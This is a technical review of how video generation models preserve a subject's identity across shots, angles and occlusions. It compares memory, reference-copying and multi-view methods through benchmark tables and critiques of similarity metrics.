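The second method is more informative because, like VideoMemory, it makes a first frame from references and then animates it. Its face similarity was nearly as high as WildActor's, but its body consistency was much lower. A good first frame may therefore preserve the face fairly well but not details it doesn't show, such as the back of a jacket. If so, VideoMemory might improve by also giving its stored pictures to the video model, as A2RD does.

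A system must update its memory to track changes during the story, such as a torn sleeve or a haircut, and these updates can introduce new errors.

### Retrieving the wrong person

If a story has two young women with brown hair, a prompt that mentions "the young woman" could retrieve either. IAMFlow treats words such as "another" and "new" as signs of a new person. It also creates a new number whenever the language model doesn't find a confident match. This avoids merging two people but may split one person into two, leaving a returning character with no stored frames under her new number.

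None of these papers counts how often a system retrieves the wrong person. VideoMemory's benchmark can't reveal such mix-ups because its instructions allow only one character per story. The closest measurement comes from IAMFlow's ablation, which changed how the system chooses frames from its archive:

| Memory | Temporal consistency |
|---|---|
| Frames chosen by identity | 80.78 |
| No identity memory | 77.85 |
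| Frames chosen by meaning alone | 74.85 |
| Frames chosen at random | 73.89 |
| Frames chosen by visual features alone | 71.08 |

All three of the poorer ways of choosing frames did worse than having no identity memory, so retrieving unsuitable frames seems to do damage. But temporal consistency also includes how smoothly the video moves from one prompt to the next, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the damage was to identity.

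### Storing a flawed frame

A memory bank can pass mistakes from shot to shot, much as a KV cache does within a take. Wei and colleagues list this as a limitation of Memento, which can write degraded shots into its memory, but they don't measure how often this happens or how far the errors spread.

IAMFlow uses a vision-language model to check frames before archiving them. Removing this check lowered temporal consistency only slightly, from 80.78 to 80.22. Seriously flawed frames may be rare, or the model may miss them because it is small (2 billion parameters) and receives frames at only 256 × 256 pixels.

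The checker can also make an error permanent. At the start of each prompt, it compares the recorded attributes with the footage and updates the record if they differ. If the video mistakenly shows a green coat as brown, the system could change the record to "brown coat".

A2RD checks and regenerates footage before storing it, which should help if the judge detects the flaw. A more direct test would be to put a known flaw into the memory and count how many later shots repeat it. None of these papers reports such an experiment.

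### Keeping an outfit the story has changed

A memory that preserves a subject's face may also preserve clothing that the prompt has since changed. Liu and colleagues report that IAMFlow can lag behind the prompt when someone suddenly changes appearance or role, because the retrieved frames still emphasise the old look. They show a failed example but don't measure how often this happens.

*CANVAS* (Mondal, Song and colleagues, 2026) plans each character's outfit for every shot before generating any images. In the paper's example, Lena wears a blue dress in the first two shots, a security jacket in the next two and the blue dress again in the fifth. The memory keeps a separate picture for each outfit instead of replacing old pictures with new ones. For the fifth shot, the system therefore retrieves the picture of her in the dress, even though its most recent picture shows her in the jacket.

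CANVAS generates storyboard stills, and a vision-language model scores faces and clothing separately. An ablation on 20 stories lowered the scores as follows:

| Removed component | Fall in face score | Fall in clothing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference picture of each character | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| Retrieval of character pictures | 1.9% | 8.3% |
| Updates to the character memory | 2.2% | 7.4% |

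The fixed reference picture contributes most to keeping both the face and the clothing consistent. Retrieval and updates matter more for clothing than for faces, as expected, since people change clothes but keep their faces. Mondal and colleagues therefore measured clothing errors, but their score doesn't distinguish an outdated outfit from any other mistake. Stills also can't show whether the outfit stays correct once the character moves.

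*MBench* (2026) scores face and appearance separately in videos where a person leaves and returns. Each score compares the person's embeddings with their average over the video, which makes it rather lenient. If half the frames show Mira and half show a stranger whose face embedding has a cosine similarity of 0 to hers, each face still has a similarity of 0.71 to the average. The appearance score is too strict when the script calls for new clothes, because a correct change from the green coat to the yellow raincoat lowers it just as an error would.

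## Do high similarity scores show that identity is preserved?

Most likeness scores compare the generated frames with the picture the model received, so a model can score well by showing the subject just as the picture does. If a user supplies a front view of a kettle and the prompt doesn't specify camera movement, a video that keeps the kettle facing forwards will score highly, even if the model would get the back wrong. *Finer-Personalization Rank* (2025) reports an extreme case in still images, where near-copies of the reference got almost perfect identity scores.

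In *Beyond Copy-Paste*, Wang and colleagues focus on this objection. One remedy is to compare the output with other photographs of the same subject, as *Meta-LoRA* does for faces, but the model can still generate an easy pose. Wang and colleagues also specify what the output must show. They call this anchored evaluation, which consists of two tests.

### Recovering a real video

The first test uses product demonstration videos, such as one in which someone opens a backpack:

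1. The system compresses the real video into a latent z and buries it in noise: noisy latent = 0.028·z + 0.972·noise.
2. The model receives this noisy latent, a prompt and three product photographs taken in a different setting.
3. The model removes the noise in the usual way.
4. The researchers crop the product out of selected frames and compare it with the same frames of the real video.

The trace of the real video that survives the noise supplies the rough layout and movement. The product's finer details have to come from the photographs, which show it in other surroundings and lighting. The ranking of the models was much the same at two slightly lower noise levels (rank correlations of 0.96 and 0.93). The ranking became less stable at a higher noise level of 0.979 because too little of the video was left to guide the models.

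The 100 videos come from Amazon product pages and cover 67 product categories. Each shows a product changing in a way that can be predicted from the photographs, such as opening or being assembled.

### Moving the camera

The second test turns the camera around a scanned object, using 100 objects from 100 categories:

1. The system takes one view of the object, with the depth of every pixel, and converts it into a cloud of points in space.
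2. It redraws the points from 49 camera positions on the way to a new view. Surfaces that the first view didn't show leave holes.
3. At each denoising step, it blends these redrawn pictures with the model's current estimate of the video:

blended frame = M · redrawn picture + (1 − M) · model's estimate

4. It uses the blended frames to steer the next step.

M is close to 0 in the holes and up to about 0.95 elsewhere, so the model has to fill the holes itself. The camera moves 35 to 50 degrees sideways and 15 to 25 degrees vertically. The model also receives three photographs of the object from angles not on the camera's path.

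Both tests average two similarity scores, one from DINOv2 and one from GME, a network designed for searching images and text. Both tests evaluate each model under two conditions. In one, the references differ from the target, as described above. In the other, they come from the target itself, as three frames of the real video or the final camera view.

### The ranking changes

Wang and colleagues tested seven open reference-to-video models. For comparison, they also used the conventional method of letting each model generate freely from one reference per item and scoring the result against that reference.

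| Model | Conventional score | Recovery, different references | Recovery, target references | Camera, different references | Camera, target references | Copying gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VACE-14B | 0.739 | 0.762 | 0.920 | 0.816 | 0.865 | 0.104 |
| SkyReels-A2-14B | 0.728 | 0.722 | 0.867 | 0.819 | 0.846 | 0.086 |
| Kaleido-14B | 0.694 | 0.739 | 0.827 | 0.805 | 0.849 | 0.066 |
| Phantom-1.3B | 0.685 | 0.764 | 0.879 | 0.846 | 0.860 | 0.065 |
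| VACE-1.3B | 0.666 | 0.720 | 0.812 | 0.821 | 0.858 | 0.065 |
| MAGREF-14B | 0.644 | 0.745 | 0.862 | 0.806 | 0.813 | 0.062 |
| Phantom-14B | 0.633 | 0.784 | 0.881 | 0.849 | 0.858 | 0.053 |

VACE-14B has the highest conventional score and Phantom-14B has the lowest. Phantom-14B ranks first on both tests when the references differ from the target, but VACE-14B ranks first on both when the references come from the target.

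The last column measures how much a model benefits from references that already show the answer:

copying gain = score with target references − score with different references

VACE-14B gains 0.158 in the recovery test (0.920 − 0.762) and 0.049 in the camera test (0.865 − 0.816), an average of 0.104. Phantom-14B gains 0.097 (0.881 − 0.784) and 0.009 (0.858 − 0.849), an average of 0.053, which is about half of VACE-14B's.

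Across the seven models, the conventional score has a correlation of 0.91 with the copying gain. The correlation is still 0.92 without VACE-14B, so one unusual model doesn't explain it. The conventional score is a poor predictor of the anchored scores. Averaged over the two tests, its correlation with them is −0.33 for different references and 0.44 for target references.

A large gain can also mean that a model does badly with different references, so gain doesn't measure copying alone. Most of VACE-14B's gain comes from the recovery test, where it ranked third with different references and first with target references. Its high gain there reflects how well it reuses a matching picture more than poor performance without one.

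The conventional score still correlates with the copying gain when other metrics replace DINOv2 and GME. The correlation is 0.84 when the gain is measured with ID-Sim, the metric trained to respond to identity, and also 0.84 with a pixel-by-pixel comparison in the camera test. VACE-14B also ranks first and Phantom-14B last on NexusScore, the subject score in OpenS2V-Eval, which has a rank correlation of 0.85 with the gain.

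### Do people agree?

Wang and colleagues collected 2,000 human comparisons, 400 for free generation and 400 for each of the four anchored conditions. In each comparison, a rater saw two videos made from the same item and chose the better one or called a tie. The researchers turned these choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor i a strength p_i so that the chance of i beating j is p_i / (p_i + p_j).

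The anchored scores ranked the models much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.91, compared with only 0.14 for the conventional score. People found Phantom-14B and VACE-14B about equally faithful to the subject, but the conventional score puts them at opposite ends of the table.

This is good evidence against the conventional score, but three things make the contrast look stronger than it is. First, the raters answered different questions. In the anchored conditions, they saw the real target and judged which video better preserved the subject. In free generation, they had no target and judged overall video quality as well as the subject. They were also told to prefer the video with fewer unnatural copying artefacts when two were otherwise comparable, which counts against models that copy.

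Second, the researchers checked the anchored scores by having people judge the anchored videos. The results show that the scores measure what people see in those tests, but not that they predict which model people would prefer in ordinary use.

Third, a correlation across seven models is imprecise. The conventional score's correlation of 0.14 has a rough 95 per cent interval of −0.69 to 0.81, and the lowest anchored correlation, 0.82, has an interval of 0.17 to 0.97.

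An earlier comparison in *AnyID* points the same way. Models had to preserve a person's hairstyle, clothing or background as well as their face. SkyReels-A2 had by far the highest DINO score for these elements, 79.87 against AnyID's 69.50, but the researchers attribute its high score to copying. It also followed the prompt poorly, scoring 54.37 for the background against AnyID's 84.79. When 20 people compared AnyID's videos with those of its rivals, they chose AnyID more than 60 per cent of the time for the consistency of these elements. In interviews afterwards, many said that naturalness had influenced their choice. People evidently judge a video's faithfulness partly by whether the subject fits the scene, which an embedding of a cropped element, such as a coat, doesn't measure.

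### Drift between two known views

The camera test also shows where along the path a model loses the subject. With different references, all the models got worse as the camera moved and the holes grew. The two Phantom models' scores fell by only about 0.05, while those of VACE, Kaleido and MAGREF fell sharply.

When the reference is the final view itself, the likeness should be highest at the end of the path. The scores at three points were:

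| Model, with the final view as reference | Frame 21 | Frame 33 | Frame 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkyReels-A2-14B | 0.845 | 0.823 | 0.870 |
| VACE-14B | 0.864 | 0.858 | 0.873 |
| Phantom-14B | 0.864 | 0.858 | 0.851 |
| Phantom-1.3B | 0.854 | 0.860 | 0.866 |

Wang and colleagues describe the curves of SkyReels-A2 and VACE-14B as V-shaped, because the likeness dips mid-video and recovers as the camera reaches the view in the reference. They interpret this as copying, since the model can reproduce the view it received but cannot generate the views in between correctly. In one example, VACE-14B filled in the hidden part of an object correctly in the last frame but inconsistently in earlier frames.

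The V shape is clear for SkyReels-A2 but slight for VACE-14B, whose score drops by only 0.006 before it rises. VACE-14B and Phantom-14B have the same score at frame 33. They differ at the end of the path, where VACE-14B, unlike Phantom-14B, benefits from the matching reference.

More reference pictures don't necessarily help a model with the views between them. As the number of references rose from none to three, the Phantom models improved steadily, by about 0.05 in total. VACE-14B improved by about 0.03 with the first reference but didn't improve further with more, while Kaleido got worse with the third. MAGREF did worse with one reference than with none.

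These small gains also show that the camera test depends little on the references. Phantom-14B scored 0.849 with three references, so it must have scored about 0.80 with a blank picture. Most of the score comes from the redrawn view and the model's general knowledge of objects.

### References from the same clip or another clip

Wang and colleagues think the models behave differently because their developers chose training references differently. References cut from the target clip encourage copying, as in Concat-ID's first training stage, while references from another clip make the model learn how the subject looks in a different pose or place.

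Phantom's training follows the second approach. Liu and colleagues matched subjects across clips with an image embedding. They discarded pairs with very low similarity, which probably showed different subjects, and pairs with very high similarity, which would have encouraged copying. This left about a million pairs. For VACE, Jiang and colleagues took faces and objects from the training videos themselves and altered them.

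The best evidence that the choice of training pairs matters comes from an experiment that held the model constant. In *Phantom-Data*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the 1.3-billion-parameter Phantom model on four kinds of pairs and tested each version on 100 cases. Six people also compared the four versions on 50 prompts and picked the best video for each prompt.

| Training references | DINO | GPT-4o's rating of likeness | Prompt following | Share of votes |
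|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same clip | 0.478 | 2.481 | 2.074 | 6% |
| Same clip, altered | 0.473 | 2.792 | 2.427 | 11% |
| Other clips, faces only | 0.354 | 2.378 | 3.022 | 7% |
| Other clips, all kinds of subject | 0.416 | 3.041 | 3.827 | 76% |

The version trained on references from the same clip had the best DINO score and the fewest votes. Altering those references hardly changed the DINO score and improved prompt following only a little. Training on references from other clips worked much better, provided they covered more than faces. The version with the most votes also had the highest GPT-4o likeness rating, but its DINO score was third.

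People voted on visual quality and prompt following as well as likeness, so the votes don't show that they found the subject more accurate. Better prompt following may explain much of the lead. But since only the training data changed, the experiment shows that changing the training pairs can move the DINO score and people's preferences in opposite directions.

It is less certain that training pairs explain the differences among Wang and colleagues' seven models. They classify SkyReels-A2, like VACE, as a model trained on references from the same clip, but Fei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SkyReels-A2*, say they retrieved reference images of people and objects from other clips to prevent copying. Many of those clips may have come from the same scene and looked nearly identical, but if this description is right, taking references from another clip is not enough to stop a model from copying.

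The two small models don't fit the explanation either. Phantom-1.3B and VACE-1.3B have the same copying gain, 0.065, although their developers chose references in opposite ways. Phantom-1.3B is better than VACE-1.3B by about 0.035 under both conditions, so it seems to be better in general rather than less prone to copying. The models also differ in architecture, since VACE supplies the reference through a side branch and Phantom puts it in the video's own sequence.

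Training only on references from other clips may hurt performance. *Kaleido* (2025) found that pairing some videos with such references reduced copying, but performance began to fall when these pairs made up 80 per cent of the data. The researchers think too many of these pairs weaken the signal that carries the subject's fine detail.

### Faces, small details and commercial models

The main tests contain no human faces. Wang and colleagues added a smaller recovery test with 50 clips of people talking and measured ArcFace similarity. Phantom-14B again scored higher with different references (0.881 against 0.855 for VACE-14B), while VACE-14B scored higher with references from the target clip (0.904 against 0.892). But the "different" references came from the same footage, some only 20 frames from the target clip, less than a second at normal frame rates. The test therefore provides little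 evidence of how well the models preserve identity with a new haircut, new lighting or a profile view.

The conventional score looks more reliable on still images of faces. In *WithAnyone*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) scored 15 image generators on MultiID-Bench, the test with a second photograph of each person. If their own model, also called WithAnyone, is left out, the other 14 rank in almost the same order by likeness to the reference as by likeness to the second photograph (rank correlation 0.94). Including WithAnyone lowers the correlation to 0.79, because it ranks eleventh by likeness to the reference and second by likeness to the second photograph. In the third phase of its training, half of the samples paired the target with a different photograph of the same person.

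Reference similarity may be a reasonable way to rank face generators that copy the reference to a similar degree, but it may be misleading when one of them has learned not to copy. Part of the agreement between the two measures is automatic, though, because copied faces score well on both.

Comparing the output with a real target doesn't make the similarity network better at noticing small errors. Shan and Yin (2026), in *A Threshold-Free Visual-Semantic Matching Metric*, tested CLIP and DINOv2 on 100 pairs of still images in which an image generator had repainted part of the subject. A good similarity score should fall as the repainted area grows. The scores' correlation with the unchanged share of the subject was −0.05 for CLIP and 0.09 for DINOv2, where a perfect measure would reach 1. Removing the background hardly helped.

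Their own measure matches points on the subject between the two images and averages how similar the matched points look, giving more weight to confident matches. Its correlation was 0.64 on the repainted images, but only 0.44 on the output of three real image generators.

Anchored scores based on DINOv2 could therefore miss a changed logo or a lost button. ID-Sim is more sensitive to such details. Phantom-14B still led the recovery test with different references when scored with ID-Sim, but the order below it changed considerably, and MAGREF fell from fourth place to last. So Phantom-14B's lead is more certain than the exact order of the other models.

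The exact tests also require access to the denoising process, which commercial services don't provide, so Wang and colleagues approximated the camera test on 30 objects by uploading the redrawn video with its holes and having each model fill them in. Kling O3 scored 0.849, Seedance 2.0 scored 0.836 and VACE-14B scored 0.799. The commercial models seem better at completing hidden surfaces, but VACE often left dark patches where the holes had been, which may have lowered its score for reasons other than identity.

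### When copying is right

*Aura* reports a rating for copying alongside its similarity scores. The rating is high when the video shows the subject in the new scene's pose and lighting, and low when it pastes in the reference unchanged. This is much easier than an anchored test and prevents a high similarity score from hiding an obvious paste. But it treats any pasted reference as a failure, even when the user wants exactly what the picture shows.

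If a shop asks for a video of its kettle from the front on a white background, and its product photograph already shows that view, the video should match the photograph, down to the lettering. Wang and colleagues tested VACE-14B and Phantom-14B on this kind of task, using a prompt that described the reference picture exactly. VACE-14B mostly reproduced the picture, sometimes adding a shadow. Phantom-14B tended to turn the object to a new angle that wasn't in the prompt, so its low conventional score is partly deserved, at least for prompts like these.

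Phantom-14B also makes less use of a matching reference. In the recovery test with frames from the real video, it scored 0.881, compared with 0.920 for VACE-14B. Wang and colleagues conclude that none of the seven models has learned when to copy and when to infer. VACE-14B may be better for a user who wants a fixed product view, and Phantom-14B for one who wants the product opened or turned.

In image-to-video generation, the first frame must copy the input image exactly, and copying is still correct while the subject should be still. Copying becomes a fault when the prompt calls for a turn or a new expression. None of the seven models was given a first frame in these tests, so the rankings don't apply directly to image-to-video generation. A similar test could start from the first frame of a real video in which a person turns their head, and compare each generated frame with a real one at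 the same angle. Training on a face recogniser's score can produce a frozen face, which would closely match the first frame but not the real frames that show the person in profile.

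## Under which conditions do the methods still fail?

Head turns make a likeness hard to preserve as well as to score. Hidden faces, unseen sides of objects, and scenes with several people or a sequence of actions cause similar trouble. Researchers have proposed a remedy for each condition, but they usually evaluate it with tests they built themselves, so the published comparisons tend to favour the new method.

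### Large head turns

An image-to-video model receives the whole first frame and gives the face no special priority. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Large Angles to Consistent Faces*, see this as a reason why faces change when heads turn. Their remedy, a mixture of facial experts, adds three descriptions of the face to a 1.3-billion-parameter Wan image-to-video model. A face network supplies one, CLIP another and DINOv2 the third. They are meant to capture identity, general look and fine detail. A small gate in each treated transformer block sets their weights:

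face feature = w_id·e_id + w_sem·e_sem + w_det·e_det, with w_id + w_sem + w_det = 1

The video attends to the result through an extra cross-attention, as in IP-Adapter, except that each block can choose its own blend.

The training set has 460,000 clips chosen for large changes of head angle. The test uses 50 other people with four prompts each, and compares every generated face with the first frame:

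| Added to the Wan model | Face similarity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.654 |
| Face-recognition features | 0.661 |
| DINOv2 features | 0.672 |
| CLIP features | 0.681 |
| All three, simply joined | 0.732 |
| All three, weighted by gates | 0.770 |

No single description helped much. Joining all three gave about two thirds of the total gain, and the gates gave the rest. If all the versions were trained on the same clips, the clips alone can't explain the improvement.

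Wang and colleagues don't report how far the heads turned in each model's videos. A model that turned the head less than prompted would score higher.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *FaithfulFaces*, deal with this by scoring each head angle separately. Their method, published in May 2026, tries to describe a person in the same way whatever the angle of the photograph:

1. A pose estimator measures how far the face in the photograph nods, turns and tilts.
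2. Wan's autoencoder and first layer turn the photograph into 1,560 tokens, and the system adds the angles to each one.
3. A trained module compares every token with a dictionary of 4,096 learned vectors, and keeps the strongest match for each vector.
4. It adds up the vectors, weighted by those matches, to get one description of the face.
5. The system adds this description to the first video token, and self-attention spreads it through the video.

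With E for the tokens and D for the dictionary, steps 3 and 4 are

W = maximum over tokens of (E·Dᵀ), S = W·D

Training makes the descriptions S of one person seen from two angles more similar, and those of different people less similar. It also adds LoRA layers to VACE-14B so that the model learns to use S. All 51,624 training clips contain a lot of head movement.

The main test has 30 people and 20 prompts, including boxing, ballet and turning round to face the camera. FaithfulFaces had an average face similarity of 0.542, compared with 0.456 for Phantom-14B and 0.382 for VACE-14B. The breakdown by angle is more informative. These scores are for heads turned to one side, and those for the other side are almost the same:

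| Model | 0–30° | 30–60° | 60–90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| VACE-14B | 0.452 | 0.341 | 0.216 |
| MAGREF | 0.461 | 0.350 | 0.229 |
| Phantom-14B | 0.485 | 0.374 | 0.251 |
| FaithfulFaces | 0.624 | 0.554 | 0.452 |

The three older models lose about half of their score between a nearly frontal view and a profile, while FaithfulFaces loses 28 per cent. Scores would also fall somewhat in real footage, but all four models were tested with the same recogniser at the same angles, so this can't account for the gap of 0.2 in profile. FaithfulFaces also leads by 0.139 in nearly frontal views, which means much of its advantage doesn't depend on the head turning.

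The ablation is unusually well controlled. Fine-tuning VACE on the same videos without the new module gave 0.414, so only a small part of the gain comes from the data. Adding the face tokens and angles but not the dictionary gave 0.426. The faces weren't frozen, since 98.6 per cent of FaithfulFaces' videos counted as dynamic, about the same as for the other models.

Still, the module learns only how profiles usually relate to frontal views, so it can't determine what a particular person looks like from the side. The test compares each generated profile with the original photograph rather than with a real profile of that person, so a plausible but wrong nose could score well.

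In the opposite case, the user has only a side view. In a test with ten people, replacing a frontal reference photograph with a non-frontal one lowered Phantom's face similarity from 0.435 to 0.216 and FaithfulFaces' from 0.522 to 0.392. Part of the drop may come from pose, but Phantom's faces collapse completely in the published examples. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that extreme rotations and heavy occlusion can still damage the likeness in their own videos.

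### Hidden and small faces

A face can be hidden in the opening picture itself. If a woman holds a bouquet in front of her face and then lowers it, an image-to-video model has to invent the face unless it receives another picture of her. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, designed their June 2026 system for such cases. It builds on Wan2.1 and accepts photographs or videos of the person in addition to the first frame:

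1. A multimodal language model picks nine pictures or short clips, favouring a variety of angles, expressions and lighting.
2. The system tiles them into a three-by-three mosaic and compresses it with Wan's autoencoder.
3. At each denoising step, it adds as much noise to the mosaic as the video contains at that point, so that the network receives both in the form it was trained on.
4. The video attends to the mosaic, mostly in the middle steps of denoising. The mosaic can't attend to the video, as in Stand-In.

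On the human part of OpenS2V-Eval, FaceSim fell from 71.9 with the full system to 62.1 with a clean mosaic, which omits the noise in step 3.

Meng and colleagues also built HardID-Celeb, a test with public figures. YawScore measures likeness when the head turns far, and OccScore measures it when something covers the face in the first frame. All the scores run from 0 to 100:

| System | FaceSim | YawScore | OccScore |
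|---|---|---|---|
| ARGUS | 76.8 | 70.8 | 64.2 |
| Stand-In | 70.1 | 58.2 | 49.1 |
| VACE-14B | 62.2 | 50.2 | 41.2 |
| BindWeave | 61.2 | 53.4 | 43.9 |
| HunyuanCustom | 59.8 | 52.1 | 42.1 |
| Hailuo | 52.1 | 49.8 | 46.7 |
| Phantom-14B | 48.7 | 48.7 | 39.8 |
| Jimeng | 41.2 | 57.8 | 45.3 |

ARGUS leads Stand-In by 6.7 points on ordinary face similarity, 12.6 on turned heads and 15.1 on hidden faces, so its advantage is largest where one picture is least adequate. But ARGUS can use nine pictures or clips, while Stand-In uses one photograph and Phantom at most four pictures. The results are therefore good evidence that more views help, but weaker evidence that the mosaic is the best way to supply them. Testing on public figures may also make the task easier, because the base model's training data probably includes many of them.

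ARGUS takes its training references from the target clip, a practice other researchers blame for copying, but it changes nearly everything around the face, including backgrounds, glasses and hairstyles. Replacing these altered references with 2,000 pairs from different videos lowered FaceSim from 71.9 to 63.0. Phantom used about a million pairs, so this experiment doesn't show that heavy alteration is better than a large set of pairs.

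Neither of the new scores covers the case where a face is clear in the first frame and later hidden by a hand. FaithfulFaces' boxing prompts produce many such moments, but its scores don't separate them from the rest. Recovery after an ordinary occlusion therefore remains poorly measured.

There is even less direct evidence about small faces. HardID-Celeb includes them, but neither of its two stress scores covers them. The training set for the mixture of facial experts excludes clips in which the face fills less than 10 per cent of the picture. IPRO raised the similarity of small faces, within the limits set by compression. Someone who needs a recognisable face in a wide shot may get a better result by generating a closer shot instead.

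### Rigid objects from new angles

Viewers quickly notice if an object such as a ring or a kettle bends. ConsID-Gen (Wu et al., CVPR 2026) uses two more photographs of the object to supply the sides missing from the first frame. The user provides all three images but doesn't need to specify the camera positions.

CLIP describes the object's appearance in the first frame. A second network, VGGT, extracts features that describe the three-dimensional structure of all three pictures. ConsID-Gen combines the appearance and structure of the first frame, adds the structure from the other two views by cross-attention, and then exchanges information between the result and the prompt. The combined tokens guide a 1.3-billion-parameter Wan2.1 model.

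The researchers needed measures that register shape. Chamfer distance compares two sets of points in space, here reconstructed from the input and from the generated video. For sets P and Q, it is usually

distance = average over p in P of (distance to the nearest q) + average over q in Q of (distance to the nearest p)

Suppose three points on a real ring lie at 0, 1 and 2 along a line, and the generated ring has them at 0, 1 and 3. Measured from either ring to the other, two points match exactly and one is off by 1, an average of 1/3, so the distance is 1/3 + 1/3 = 0.67. An undistorted copy would score 0 even if its colour or engraving were wrong.

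MEt3R compares pairs of frames from the video. For each pair, it estimates the three-dimensional scene, projects image features from one view into the other, and measures how much the features differ. This detects a stone that slides around its setting as the camera moves. But MEt3R doesn't use the original photograph, so a ring that is wrong in the same way in every frame can still score well.

The test has 241 product videos from online shops and 370 videos from public or synthetic sources. Lower is better in every column:

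| Model | Chamfer, products | MEt3R, products | Chamfer, public | MEt3R, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1-1.3B | 0.106 | 0.140 | 0.150 | 0.132 |
| Wan2.2-5B | 0.092 | 0.183 | 0.139 | 0.159 |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.102 | 0.227 | 0.138 | 0.213 |
| Wan2.1-14B | 0.087 | 0.157 | 0.132 | 0.096 |
| ConsID-Gen | 0.100 | 0.098 | 0.128 | 0.132 |

ConsID-Gen has the best score in two columns, and Wan2.1-14B, a model about ten times its size with no extra views, has the best score in the other two. The 7.26 per cent improvement in Chamfer distance that Wu and colleagues report on the public set matches a comparison with HunyuanVideo. The improvement over Wan2.1-14B, the closest rival, is 3.4 per cent. ConsID-Gen is better than the Wan model of its own size in three columns and level with it in the fourth.

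Wu and colleagues attribute drift partly to missing views, but their ablation gives this only modest support. On VBench's score for likeness to the input picture, the baseline scored 96.30, adding the geometry encoder gave 96.29, and adding the two views gave 96.97. The full model, which also lets text and image features interact, reached 98.48. More than two thirds of the gain came from this last step, which added no new view. The ablation used only 60 videos and didn't include Chamfer distance or MEt3R, the measures most likely to show the benefit of extra views.

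The method's videos also sometimes degrade or collapse when the input contains distracting structures such as grid paper. Since the training videos show rigid objects, the results may not extend to a dress or a soft bag.

### Do text-to-video models keep identity better?

Wu and colleagues support their design by claiming that text-to-video models preserve identity better than image-to-video models. Wan2.1 scored 96.72 from text and 91.84 from an image, while CogVideoX1.5 scored 95.77 from text and 91.30 from an image. The researchers conclude that image-to-video models combine text and image features too late.

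The scores don't support the claim, because they come from VBench's subject consistency metric, which only compares frames with one another. A text-to-video model can generate any ring and score well if that ring stays roughly the same across frames.

VBench has a separate score for likeness to the input picture. Wan2.1's image-to-video model gets 96.60 on it, and the text-to-video models have no score because they have no input picture. The two kinds of model also made different videos. A text-to-video model can generate a simple object from an easy view, while an image-to-video model has to continue from the user's picture. The gap of almost five points shows that the text-to-video clips changed less from frame to frame, perhaps because they were easier or moved less. Late fusion may still be a weakness, but ConsID-Gen's ablation is better evidence of that than this comparison.

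### Several people and sequences of actions

The mixture of facial experts and FaithfulFaces handle one person at a time. A challenge at the ACM Multimedia 2026 conference included broader tasks. In Track 1, entrants generated a video of a person from a photograph and a prompt. Track 2 added a timeline, such as one action for the first two seconds and another for the next three, and could involve several people, animals or objects. Automatic scores and human judgments both counted towards the result.

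*Chronos* came first in Track 2 and tied for first in Track 1. Besides rewriting the prompt, it works in three steps:

1. An image generator draws the subject in the requested scene. This anchor frame becomes the first frame of the video. For a sequence of actions, the generator draws further anchors, each based on earlier ones.
2. Several video models animate the anchors. Track 1 used Wan2.2 and ByteDance's Seedance, and Track 2 used two versions of Wan, one of which fills in the footage between a first and a last frame.
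3. Software scores each result for likeness, prompt following, motion and quality, and keeps the one with the highest weighted total. If the winner does very badly on a critical score, a person reviews it.

The team also compared Chronos with other methods, using its own automatic scores. RefAlign, one of the rivals, is a reference-to-video model from March 2026. In Track 2, the prompt score compares each segment with its own action:

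| Track | Method | Likeness | Prompt following | Motion | Naturalness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chronos | 0.684 | 0.641 | 0.431 | 0.673 | 0.677 |
| 1 | RefAlign | 0.800 | 0.634 | 0.295 | 0.484 | 0.621 |
| 1 | Phantom-14B | 0.717 | 0.624 | 0.210 | 0.571 | 0.621 |
| 1 | Stand-In | 0.240 | 0.629 | 0.459 | 0.555 | 0.504 |
| 2 | Chronos | 0.440 | 0.541 | 0.148 | 0.706 | 0.610 |
| 2 | Phantom-14B | 0.414 | 0.543 | 0.211 | 0.639 | 0.573 |
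| 2 | RefAlign | 0.388 | 0.539 | 0.162 | 0.581 | 0.543 |
| 2 | Stand-In | 0.184 | 0.566 | 0.303 | 0.635 | 0.510 |

In Track 1, RefAlign has by far the best likeness but the least natural videos. In one example, the person stays recognisable but doesn't place a golf ball as the prompt asks. Someone who cared only about the face would still choose RefAlign, so the ranking by total score depends on how the measures are weighted.

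Track 2 tests whether subjects perform actions in order, yet Chronos produces the least motion of the four methods and matches the individual actions no better than Phantom or Stand-In. It scores highest on likeness, smoothness and picture quality, but all three are easier to achieve when there is little motion.

An ablation on 100 cases per track suggests that the trade-off between likeness and motion comes from fixing the last frame as well as the first. In Track 2, animating the anchors from the first frame alone gave a likeness score of 0.534 and a motion score of 0.196. Fixing both frames raised likeness to 0.591 but lowered motion to 0.151. In Track 1, likeness fell from 0.756, with VACE using the reference directly, to about 0.68 after the team added anchor frames. A still generated by another model can lose some of the person's likeness before the animation begins.

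*Keyframe-Anchored Identity Preservation for Sequential-Action Video Generation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, which took third place in Track 2. It generates a keyframe of each action's final pose from the reference photograph and the previous keyframe, then uses a video model to generate the frames in between. Supplying the photograph each time should limit the errors that one keyframe passes to the next. Even so, face similarity averaged only 0.439 over 200 test cases.

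The challenge's published scores don't separate scenes with one subject from scenes with several, so they don't show how often a method swaps two people or gets one of them wrong. *Identity-GRPO* targets these errors more directly with reward training, which improved both VACE and Phantom.

### The best of several runs

The leading entries often selected from several models or candidates. Chronos chose between video models. Liu and colleagues tried several random starting noises for each segment, denoised each slightly, and kept the one whose first frame had the best face similarity. *Identity-Preserving Text-to-Video Generation via Agentic Enhancement and Semantic Repair* (Gao, Hua and colleagues, 2026), the joint winner of Track 1, produced five candidates for each case and kept the highest-scoring one. The 2025 winner, *Identity-Preserving Text-to-Video Generation via Training-Free Prompt,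 Image, and Guidance Enhancement* (2025), also picked the best results from several methods.

This is sensible in a competition, and in a studio that can afford it. But it changes what the results measure. If a single run gets the person right with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A generator that fails half the time has a 97 per cent chance of producing at least one good video in five attempts. A strong entry could therefore come from a model that is unreliable for anyone who runs it once. The estimate assumes that attempts fail independently, so it is too high for hard cases. A model that can't draw a profile, for example, may fail all five times.

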